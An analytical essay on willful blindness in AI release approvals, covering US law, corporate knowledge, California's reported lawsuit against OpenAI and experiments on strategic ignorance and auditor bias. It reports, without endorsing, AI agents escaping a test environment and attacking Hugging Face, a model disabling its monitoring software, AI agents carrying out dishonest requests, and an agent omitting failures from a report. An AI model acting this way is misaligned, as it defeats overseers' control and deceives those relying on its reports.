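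Farah approves tomorrow's launch knowing that the test has run for only two of its four days. If the first two days went well and she expects the model to pass, she doesn't believe there is a high probability of danger, though she may be reckless. If the model got into a network on the second day and she then refused an extension, her case is much closer to Dora's. A court would need the interim results and evidence of who set the deadline and whether Farah could have moved it. Similarly, the day that SecureBio lost when it examined OpenAI's Astra doesn't prove anything about anyone's motives without such evidence. If Farah had told the agency that the test was complete, the court wouldn't need this evidence, because she knew that was false.

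Courts have also differed on whether someone in Farah's position must act to stay ignorant to count as willfully blind, or whether failing to ask is enough. Alito wrote of "deliberate actions" and "active efforts". But in a 2016 decision that sets no precedent, the Ninth Circuit held that a jury could find deliberate ignorance in a failure to inquire. Strangers had offered the defendant $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat. He rode for hours in a van to a deserted beach at midnight, while others in the van talked audibly about unloading marijuana. In *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), which involved a landlord whose tenants ran a gambling business, the federal appeals court in Chicago required more, holding that a lack of curiosity was different from acting to avoid the truth. Under that approach, Farah probably wouldn't count as willfully blind if nobody had offered her an extension.

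### Is avoiding the truth as bad as knowing it?

By the time of *Global-Tech*, Kennedy was on the Supreme Court, and he was the only justice to dissent. He questioned the old assumption that the willfully blind are as culpable as those who know. He asked whether a lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying in court is as bad as one who knowingly arranges the lie. Kennedy thought the answer was not obvious and cited several scholars who had written about the problem.

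David Luban compared two characters in "Contrived Ignorance" (1999). The fox intends to go ahead whatever the truth is, and stays ignorant to protect himself from blame. The ostrich can't face the truth, and might have stopped if she had learned it. Luban considered the fox at least as blameworthy as someone who knows, but was more lenient towards an ostrich who would have stopped. Dora sounds like a fox, because she worries about having the result on paper. That would be hard to prove, though, because nobody can observe what she would have done after seeing a bad result, and she may not know herself.

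Douglas Husak and Craig Callender (1994) denied that willfully ignorant people always deserve as much blame as people who know. They also argued that when a law prohibits doing something "knowingly", a court that convicts a person who didn't know is punishing her for something legislators did not prohibit, even if she is as much to blame as someone who knew. Kennedy made this argument in both of his dissents. It is weaker against the Model Penal Code, because people can read there in advance that awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge.

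Alexander Sarch defends a limited version of the doctrine in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). He argues that people have a duty to inform themselves before they do something risky. Someone who breaches this duty badly enough can be as culpable as someone who knows, because she is to blame both for taking the risk and for failing to check. This seems more useful than Luban's approach for judging AI approvals, because a developer's records can show that a test would have taken four days and cost little. If Sarch is right, Dora may also deserve more blame than Jewell, since finding out was her job.

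Some people have good reasons for not finding out. A biosecurity evaluator might stop a model before it finished writing instructions for making a pathogen, because the finished instructions would be dangerous to have. She would be deliberately avoiding proof of what the model can do, but it would be odd to blame her if her report said that the model could probably finish the task.

### What an organisation knows

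Dora, Emil and Farah each made the decision alone, but at a real developer the relevant facts may be spread across many people. Suppose a tester has seen a model disable its monitoring software, an engineer knows that the launch plan relies on that software, and the executive who approves the release knows neither fact. Together the employees know enough to see that the safeguard will fail, but none of them knows enough individually.

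In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a jury instruction that a bank knew everything its employees, between them, knew through their work. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. The court reasoned that companies divide up knowledge along with the work, so what a company knows is the sum of the pieces.

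Other courts have refused to go so far. In *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010), a nursing-home resident had died after leaving the building in her wheelchair and falling down the front steps. She was not wearing the alarm bracelet she needed, and several employees had played some part in that. The highest court in Massachusetts would not find the company reckless by adding together what each employee had known and done when no single employee had been reckless.

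The same year, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the method in a civil case whose facts resemble an AI audit. A contractor named SAIC had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on radioactive materials. SAIC had certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but it did business with companies that had a stake in the subject. A jury found it liable. The appeals court threw out the finding that SAIC had knowingly made false claims, because the trial judge had let jurors add up what different employees knew.

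Willful blindness is even harder than knowledge to attribute to a company by combining what different employees thought and did. If one employee suspects that a model is dangerous and another cancels the test to save money, neither has deliberately avoided the truth. The case for willful blindness would be stronger if an executive had arranged for suspicions never to reach the person who signs off on the release. Procedures that collect the test results in one report for one committee, as OpenAI's do, therefore have a legal effect as well as a practical one, because the committee's members can't easily claim that only somebody else in the company knew.

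### Directors and government contractors

Company law puts a broader duty on directors. In Delaware, where OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both incorporated, a judge held in *Caremark* (1996) that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that news of serious problems reaches them. The state's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or set one up and consciously fail to monitor it. Directors can therefore breach this duty without suspecting any particular problem, whereas willful blindness requires suspicion.

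The Delaware Supreme Court applied the duty in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died in a listeria outbreak that health officials traced to the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. According to the shareholder who sued, managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for discussing food safety. The court let the case proceed because safety was essential to a company that sold only food. Safety is at least as central to the business of an AI developer whose model could cause a catastrophe, so the developer's directors would be unwise to leave it entirely to managers.

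However, shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, so someone injured by an AI system normally could not. Shareholders must also show bad faith, which is difficult. OpenAI's board already has a safety committee, so a shareholder would probably have to prove that its members consciously ignored warnings. In 2023, a Delaware judge ruled in a case about McDonald's that corporate officers also have a duty of oversight, which could matter for the executives who make release decisions.

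Congress wrote deliberate ignorance into the False Claims Act, under which SAIC's case arose. A company that makes a false claim for federal money is liable if it knew the claim was false, acted in deliberate ignorance of the truth, or recklessly disregarded it. In *SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court described deliberate ignorance under the Act as being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding steps to check it. A substantial risk is easier to prove than the high probability required in *Global-Tech*. A developer that sold a model to a federal agency using false assurances about safety testing might therefore be liable under the Act even if its managers had deliberately avoided asking about the tests. But the Act protects public money, so it wouldn't cover an ordinary release to consumers.

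### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of "knowingly developing" advanced models without adequate safeguards. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants court orders, any profits from misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves.

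Bonta mainly accuses OpenAI of acting despite knowing the danger, rather than of avoiding that knowledge. He alleges that the company chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a similar charge, "the known testing of a dangerous product without oversight". Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. Staff who saw a sign and ignored it may have been reckless or worse, while those who missed it may have been only negligent or not at fault. To show willful blindness, Bonta would need something like a message from a manager who strongly suspected an escape and told engineers not to check the network logs.

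He probably doesn't need to show it. A company can break California's unfair competition law without intending any harm, and a fraud claim under that law requires only that the public was likely to be deceived. A judge may consider willfulness when setting the penalty. Knowledge could matter more to the nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers had actually known about the hazard when they promoted the paint, though it accepted circumstantial evidence. If a court treats OpenAI's tests similarly, the two sides may argue about what the company's staff knew and whether they avoided learning more.

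Bonta emphasizes that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections from models during experiments. This can be legitimate in capability tests, but it makes the security of the test environment more important. Bonta alleges that the environment was flawed and that OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also told the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges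 it endangered the public* noted that OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" before the lawsuit. The legal argument about knowledge will depend on what OpenAI's staff had noticed before the attack, while these statements mostly concern what the company did afterward.

Bonta says OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details of all the incidents. International Business Times UK pointed out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed them, and news reports over the following week mentioned no later filing. In a newsletter that week, Bonta wrote that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*. That phrase sounds closer to recklessness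 than "missed signs" does. In a separate and equally untested complaint, the Florida Attorney General explicitly alleges "reckless and willful conduct" by Sam Altman and seeks to hold him personally liable.

### Laws that require developers to look

Willful blindness is hard to prove because it requires evidence of what someone believed. If the law requires a test, a regulator can show that the test is missing without proving what anyone believed.

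California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes some duties of this kind. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

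If Dora's company had promised the network test in its framework, cancelling the test could break the law whatever she believed about the result. The same would be true if Emil had overlooked a test that his company's framework required. Dora would find it hard to use the good-faith exception because she had avoided the evidence.

But SB 53 largely lets developers choose their own tests. A company could promise a shallow test, run it faithfully and learn very little. The EU's AI Act makes this harder because it requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing.

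A duty to report incidents can give companies a reason not to look for them. Under SB 53, a developer generally has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. A company that monitors its agents badly will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring large developers to explain in their frameworks how they identify such incidents and then to do what they have written, even if they committed to little.

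## Laboratory experiments on avoiding information, sharing responsibility and being paid

A court deciding whether a reviewer avoided the truth must work out, perhaps years later, what she believed and what she could easily have learned. Experimenters can set both in advance. They offer people free information about how a choice will affect someone else and count how many decline it. Researchers use the term "strategic ignorance" for turning down free or cheap information about how one's choice affects others.

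### A button that half the participants left alone

Most of this research builds on one small experiment. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked people to choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. The choice also determined how much an anonymous stranger would get, under one of two payment schemes.

| Choice | Conflict version | Harmony version |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the stranger |
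| B | $5 for the chooser, $5 for the stranger | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger |

Of the participants who knew from the start that they were in the conflict version, 74% took the fair option, giving up a dollar so that the stranger got four more. Others knew only that the two versions were equally likely and that they could click a button to find out which was real. When it was the conflict version, only 37% of this group took the fair option. About half of them never clicked, and all of those took the $6. Of those who did click, 75% took the fair option, about the same share as among participants who knew from the start.

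The samples were small, with 19 choosers in the open condition and 32 who had the button. The button was also a flawed test, because clicking it took a little effort and delayed the payment, and people tend to stick with the default. In a comment on the original paper, Larson and Capra (2009) replaced the button with two folders, one marked to reveal the stranger's payment and one marked not to. Every chooser had to open one, so looking and not looking took the same effort, and the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. Among their 54 students, half of whom were choosers, the share of fair choices in the conflict version fell from 78% to 22% when choosers could avoid knowing the stranger's payment. Just over half opened the folder marked not to reveal the payment.

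Larger samples show the same effect, but it is typically smaller than in the original experiment. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided the information. The option to avoid it reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the drop that Dana, Weber and Kuang had seen. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, two members of the team reported that 55% of people were generous when they knew the consequences, and 39% when they could choose whether to know.

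None of these participants would count as willfully blind under the US Supreme Court's test, which requires believing there is a high probability of the fact being avoided. They thought there was a 50% chance that taking the $6 would cost the stranger money. Dora, the invented reviewer who cancelled a test because she was certain of a bad result, had far more reason to look. The experiments are closer to a milder and probably more common case, in which a reviewer thinks a log file might contain bad news and doesn't open it.

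### An excuse, or just not looking

The usual explanation is that not knowing lets people take the extra dollar without feeling selfish. But some participants may have missed the button or been bored. Similarly, an approver who never opens an attachment could be protecting herself, or she could just have more attachments than she has time to read.

People who stay ignorant nearly always take the $6, but this proves little, as *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) explains. For someone who hasn't looked, the stranger can expect $3 on average from either option. Taking $5 instead of $6 would cost the chooser a dollar and do the stranger no good on average, so even a wholly unselfish person who had overlooked the button would take the $6.

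Vu and colleagues tried a better test, comparing people who chose to look at the information with people who received it automatically. If people missed the information only by accident, the two groups should behave alike, but those who chose to look were seven percentage points more likely to be generous. Taken at face value, this means that about 62% of the people who looked were generous, compared with 55% of everyone when informed. It follows that a little under half of those who didn't look would have been generous if someone had told them, and the rest would have been selfish anyway.

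The seven-point gap rules out pure accident, but it doesn't show that people were looking for an excuse. Someone who intends to take the $6 whatever happens has no reason to click for the information. Her failing is indifference to the stranger, which is different from needing an excuse and may be worse.

Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, separated the explanations by changing only who received the $6 or $5, which went to a third person instead of the chooser. A participant in this version gains nothing from either option, so she has no selfishness to hide. If she still doesn't look, she must have some other reason. Exley and Kessler subtracted the rate of ignorance in this version from the rate in the ordinary game to estimate how much of the ignorance there came from people protecting their image, in their own eyes or anyone else's.

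Six studies with 6,421 participants all found some excuse-seeking, but less than half as much as an older method had suggested. That method took the share of people who avoid the information and subtracted the share who are selfish when they have it. In the original experiment, 44% avoided it and 26% were selfish when informed, so 18% apparently needed an excuse. Some of that 18% may instead have avoided the information because they were confused or lazy.

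The newest evidence suggests that the excuse is even rarer. Tho Pesch and colleagues had the same people make several decisions, to see who avoided information only when it suited them. In one decision, participants divided money between themselves and a charity. In another, they divided it between two charities, choosing between a fair split and a larger total. In a third, one option was plainly better for one charity and no worse for the other, so the choice involved no trade-off.

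| Decision | Stayed ignorant | Shift in choices when ignorance was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Self or charity | 22.5% | 12.1 points |
| One charity or another, with a trade-off | 20.4% | 12.5 points |
| One charity or another, with no trade-off | 13.5% | 5.7 points |

Having their own money at stake did not significantly change how often people avoided the information. The trade-off did, which suggests that some people avoid facts to escape a hard choice, even if neither option would benefit them. A safety reviewer might likewise leave a worrying result unread because she dreads choosing between her colleagues' work and strangers' safety, and not because she wants to be able to say later that she didn't know.

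Some participants behaved as the excuse theory predicts. About 17% gave to the charity when they knew the consequences but took the money when they could avoid knowing, while only 3% did the reverse. When participants' own money was at stake, 41% of the decisions to avoid information came from people who stayed ignorant only in that setting, and about half of those people were generous when fully informed. So roughly a fifth of the decisions to avoid information fit the pattern of a generous person staying ignorant in order to act selfishly. The true share of excuse-seeking could be higher, since consistently selfish people may also prefer not to be reminded that they are selfish.

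How experimenters present the information seems to strongly affect how many people avoid it. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports ignorance rates from 16% to 73% across 14 studies. In an experiment Grossman published in 2014, ignorance was highest when people had to act to get the information, lower when they had to choose one way or the other, and lowest when they had to act to avoid it. Time pressure and more expensive information also increase ignorance. But Larson and Capra's folders forced everyone to choose, and half of their participants still chose not to know. Some researchers have found no effect, including in Norway and in some studies of donations. *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*, an online study with a broader sample than the usual students, also called for a re-examination of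 the effect.

An AI developer can put failed tests on the first page of the release file without knowing why reviewers leave results unread. This would help both distracted reviewers and those avoiding the results, but it wouldn't address tests that nobody has run. A serious test of a model can take days of staff time. If people decline information more often when getting it takes more time or money, experiments that let participants reveal it for free by clicking a button may understate how often reviewers go without it.

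### When one refusal makes a difference

Dana, Weber and Kuang also had two people decide together. According to Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), the stranger got the bad deal only if both deciders chose it, so either could have prevented it alone. People were still much more likely to make the selfish choice than when they decided by themselves. This casts doubt on the idea that giving every reviewer a veto will make each of them careful, since each can leave it to a colleague to object.

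*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) studied the opposite rule, under which one selfish choice was enough to cause the harm. The researchers showed 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a video of how a healthy young mouse would die, then offered them €10 to agree to the killing. Laboratories would otherwise have gassed all of these mice as surplus, so the experiment saved some, but the participants learned this only afterwards. Of the 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse, 46% took the money.

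The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without seeing one another's choices. If anyone in a group took the money, all eight of its mice would die, but only those who took it would be paid. In these groups, 58.6% took the money, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in 25. At least one person in every group took it, so all the groups' mice died.

The explanation is what economists call being pivotal, which means that one's own choice changes the outcome. Let *p* be the chance that a participant's refusal will save the mice, and *c* be how bad their deaths would be to her, as a multiple of what €10 is worth to her. If she cares only about consequences, she takes the money when *c* × *p* is no more than 1. Someone who would pay €50 to save the mice therefore refuses if she thinks her refusal has more than a 20% chance of saving them. When she decides alone, *p* is 1.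 In a group, *p* depends on the other seven, and the more of them she expects to take the money, the less likely she thinks it is that refusing will save the mice.

Participants' own estimates fit this account. The less likely they thought it was that everyone else would refuse the money, the more often they took it. They might have given low estimates to excuse themselves, so in a second experiment Falk and colleagues also asked 87 people with nothing at stake to predict what would happen. Those predictions were about the same as the participants' estimates. If anything, participants overestimated the chance that everyone else would refuse. At the rates in the mouse experiment, the chance that seven other people would all refuse was about 0.2%.

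The second experiment replaced the mice with a donation to children with cancer, and gave similar results. Some 39.7% of people deciding alone kept €10 rather than donate €15, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. When the groups repeated the decision after learning that someone had destroyed the donation, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 points, while the share among people deciding alone hardly changed. In a version where group members chose one after another and could see the earlier choices, about 95% took the money once somebody else had. But in both experiments, about 18% of the people who were certain that refusing the money would achieve nothing refused it anyway.

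This may not be diffusion of responsibility in Bandura's sense. A participant who correctly believes that the mice will die whatever she does may feel fully responsible for her actions and simply see no benefit in giving up €10. But eight people who each reason this way can together cause a result that most of them would have paid to prevent.

The chance that one reviewer's refusal decides whether an AI system is approved depends on how the developer combines the votes. The table gives this chance for eight reviewers who each approve a given system with probability 0.9, independently of the others.

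| Rule for release | One refusal is decisive when | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All eight must approve | The other seven approve | 0.9⁷, about 48% |
| Five of the eight must approve | Exactly four of the other seven approve | 35 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1³, about 2.3% |
| One approval is enough | The other seven refuse | 0.1⁷, or one in 10 million |

If a reviewer expects a release to cause 50 deaths on average, her refusal prevents about 24 on average under the first rule and almost none under the last. Under the first rule, where everyone must approve, the eighth signature is decisive once seven colleagues have signed. Their approval is therefore a reason to read the file more carefully, rather than the usual excuse for reading it less carefully. The two-person experiment suggests that people may not see it that way.

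Real approvers don't decide independently, because they read the same report and talk to each other. If the other seven always voted together and approved nine times in ten, a refusal would be decisive 90% of the time under the first rule and 10% under the last. More importantly, a committee that only gives advice, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, has no veto. A member's objection matters only if it changes the recommendation and the recommendation changes the executives' minds. If she believes they would release the model regardless, she is in much the same position as someone in Falk's groups.

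The same reasoning drives competition between developers. If one company's release is enough to create a particular danger, each company can say that its own restraint is useless. But the mice could die only once, so a second decision to kill them added no harm, whereas a second dangerous model may add users, victims and methods of attack. A delay of several months may also give hospitals time to prepare. When harm adds up like this, one company's restraint achieves something even if a rival releases its model.

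### Handing over the decision

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people who hand a decision to someone else, rather than share it, also avoid the blame. Each group had two potential deciders and two recipients. The money could be divided equally, with 5 units each, or unfairly, with 9 for each decider and 1 for each recipient. The first decider could choose a division or pass the choice to the second, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair one. Afterwards a recipient could pay a small amount to reduce the others' earnings, which the researchers used as a measure of blame.

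When the second decider chose the unfair division, recipients mostly punished him and punished the person who had passed him the choice much less. The first deciders seem to have expected this and to have delegated more to avoid punishment than to get another opinion, since they delegated far more often when recipients could punish than when they couldn't.

Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman took this further in 2013 by letting the second person choose only between two unfair divisions. The first person still escaped some of the punishment, even though the second could not have made the result fair. This should worry an outside evaluator who is named in a release announcement. If the public reacts as those recipients did, an executive could protect himself by consulting reviewers who cannot stop him. A court or a regulator would probably be harder to fool than the students in the experiment,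 because it could examine who had the power to decide.

Nils Köbis and colleagues published 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In many of the studies, participants took a standard honesty test in which they saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the result themselves, compared with about three quarters when they had to write explicit rules for a machine to report it. When they only had to set the machine's general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% remained fully honest.

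The vagueness of the instruction seems to have mattered more than the presence of a machine. Someone who writes a rule such as "when the die shows 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit may not even think of it as a request to lie. Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, for either human or AI agents. People didn't consistently ask the AI for more cheating than they asked of humans, but the AI was much more likely to carry out a fully dishonest request. Explicit prohibitions reduced the AI's compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The language models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may obey at different rates.

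Managers at an AI developer could set goals for software in the same way. A manager who tells an AI agent to "get the evaluation report ready for Thursday's launch" hasn't asked it to leave out the failures. If the agent leaves them out, the manager can sincerely say he never told it to, and the reviewers who read the report may not know that anything is missing. Köbis and colleagues didn't test this situation, and an agent with good instructions might report failures more reliably than a tired employee would. Their results support writing down what the agent must include, but they don't show that managers should avoid using one.

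### Taking the client's side

Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman asked whether people who work for one side of a dispute merely say what the client wants or come to believe it. (This is a different Moore from the one whose questionnaire measures moral disengagement.) In their 2010 paper *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, participants read the same information about a fictional company for sale and estimated the company's value. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one of them.

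The auditors' public valuations favoured their clients. The researchers then asked for their private valuations and gave them a financial incentive to be accurate. The private valuations were still biased, although they should have moved back towards the middle if the auditors had knowingly shaded their public figures. Bazerman, Moore and George Loewenstein had described a similar experiment in *Harvard Business Review* in 2002, in which the private estimates of the sellers' auditors were on average 30% higher than those of the buyers' auditors.

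These auditors resemble Ben, the invented reviewer who came to believe what he wanted to believe. Threatening them with punishment for lying would do little good, because they aren't lying. Disclosing who pays them might help readers discount their conclusions, but it wouldn't correct the auditors' judgement. Protecting them from bias would mean changing whose side they are on before they see the evidence.

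There are other possible reasons for the agreement between public and private figures. People who have just given one number may be reluctant to contradict it, and those who have argued a case may remember the points in its favour better than the points against. Both effects could also occur among a developer's evaluators, who draft conclusions and defend them in meetings. A more important limitation is that the participants were playing a role for an hour. Professional auditors have training, a licence and a reputation to lose, which might reduce the bias, but they also have years of friendly dealings with the client and hopes of more work, which might increase it. The 2002 article reported that practising auditors, too, judged invented accounts more favourably when they imagined that the company had hired them. They had no real client, though, so a later field trial in the Indian state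 of Gujarat is much better evidence of what happens when auditors are paid differently.

### Retractions and a missing experiment

In 2012 five researchers, including Bazerman, reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. This would have been an easy change to make to release approval forms. But in 2020 the same researchers and two colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the effect, and in 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated data in one of the original experiments, which involved car insurance. The journal retracted the paper that year. These findings remove the evidence for moving the signature line, but they are not evidence against making reviewers sign in their own names.

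Another journal withdrew a paper on dishonesty and creativity in 2023. In 2018, a large project across many laboratories had failed to confirm a famous claim that people cheat less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. None of the main experiments described above on ignorance, shared decisions, delegation or auditor bias appears to have been retracted, but some have stronger support than others. Dozens of studies have repeated the button experiment, with varying results. Falk and colleagues reproduced their own finding with a different kind of harm. The auditor experiment has had far less independent checking than its influence on the debate about auditing warrants.

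Even a perfectly reliable experiment of this kind differs greatly from a release meeting. As Big Think noted about the research that Vu and colleagues pooled, most participants were European or American, and they made one-off choices in a laboratory. They stood to gain a few dollars and would never meet the person they had hurt. An approver at an AI developer may have shares worth millions, and may also worry about causing a catastrophe. She works for years with the same colleagues, who can notice what she failed to read. Some of these differences would make her more careful than a laboratory participant and others less careful, and no one can work out the net effect from the existing studies.

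Apparently nobody has published an experiment on people making real AI release decisions. A developer could run one without endangering anyone by adding a few old release files with known faults to its reviewers' ordinary work and offering an optional test with each. It could then compare how often reviewers ask for the test when the launch date is close and when there is plenty of time, with equally worrying first results in both cases.

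## Field studies of auditors paid by the firms they audit

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested new rules for working pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. A factory there could lose its electricity over a bad audit report.

Since 1996 the High Court of Gujarat had required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its audit firm. Auditors were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler smoke, and send a report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that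 filed inaccurate reports could lose its licence.

Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800). Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, some auditors were presumably recording readings they had never taken. The regulator reviewed the reports only cursorily, and industry groups had gone to court to abolish the scheme because nobody followed up on them.

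### What changed in Gujarat

The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to a new arrangement and kept the other 240 on the old one. Under the new arrangement, the researchers chose an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to a random 20% of the places where auditors had taken readings, typically about ten days later, and measured the same pollutants again.

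In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of factories under the old arrangement. The table gives the results there for particles in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

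| Particle level | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

The auditors' readings bunched just under the limit, but the colleges' readings didn't. Bunching alone wouldn't prove that anyone lied, because factory owners might clean their smoke just enough to comply, or officials might have chosen a limit that most factories could narrowly meet. But in either case the colleges' readings would have bunched too. Auditors also reported some factories as much dirtier than they were, probably because writing down a safe-looking number cost less than measuring a very low one.

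Across all the pollutants, about 56% of the colleges' readings at these factories were within the limit, compared with about 84% of the auditors'. From this difference, Duflo and colleagues estimate that auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of all readings. The new arrangement cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

These figures give a real counterpart to the earlier hypothetical reviewers, who stopped 80%, 20% or none of the unsafe systems. If auditors never reported false violations, they caught about 35% of the excessive readings under the old arrangement and about 86% under the new one. About a third of the passes were false under the old arrangement, compared with about 8% under the new one.

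In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. The same firms were more willing to report violations when the client had not chosen them, so better firms joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued under the new arrangement, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

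The trial seems to have reduced mainly deliberate dishonesty. An auditor who invents a reading without visiting the boiler knows it is false, whereas participants in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's laboratory study of auditor bias apparently believed their slanted valuations. Random re-measurement might have less effect on Ben, the hypothetical reviewer who talked himself into believing that a model was safe, although he might also have reasoned differently if the developer hadn't been his client.

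### Why the factories cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new arrangement. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. For readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of its actions. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. A moderately dirty factory therefore had little reason to fear an honest auditor. The size of the average effect is uncertain, because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few factories under the old arrangement. When the researchers capped the top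 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

Between a quarter and just over a third of the factories in each group submitted no audit in a given year. Some were probably exempt or had closed, but the researchers suspected that especially dirty factories were avoiding the audit. The new arrangement didn't make factories more likely to submit one.

### Which change made the difference

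Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each one separately and doubted that some of the changes would work alone. An auditor who was paid more but faced no risk of a check could keep the extra money. If the factory still chose its auditor, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable even with some checks. An auditor drawn at random but paid the old price couldn't afford to take the measurements.

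The study offers some clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution at factories under the new arrangement fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began. This suggests that accuracy pay made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed with the new year could have contributed. Higher income alone seems unlikely to explain the honesty, since audit firms that earned the better fee at some factories kept misreporting at others.

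The trial therefore doesn't show whether an AI developer could keep choosing its own evaluators if it also paid for random checks of their work. The Gujarat results support the reforms as a package, so a developer that adopted only the cheapest one couldn't cite the trial as evidence that it works alone. The trial also lasted only two years, and the people doing the checks might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

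### When borrowers began to pay for their own ratings

The American bond market made roughly the opposite change. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and investors once paid for these grades. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds during the four years between the switches.

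While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, so the rise can't be explained by S&P rating better companies after 1974. They also found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds on which it could expect higher fees or which had lower credit quality. If S&P had changed its methods that year for an unrelated reason, the change would be unlikely to raise ratings for only those bonds.

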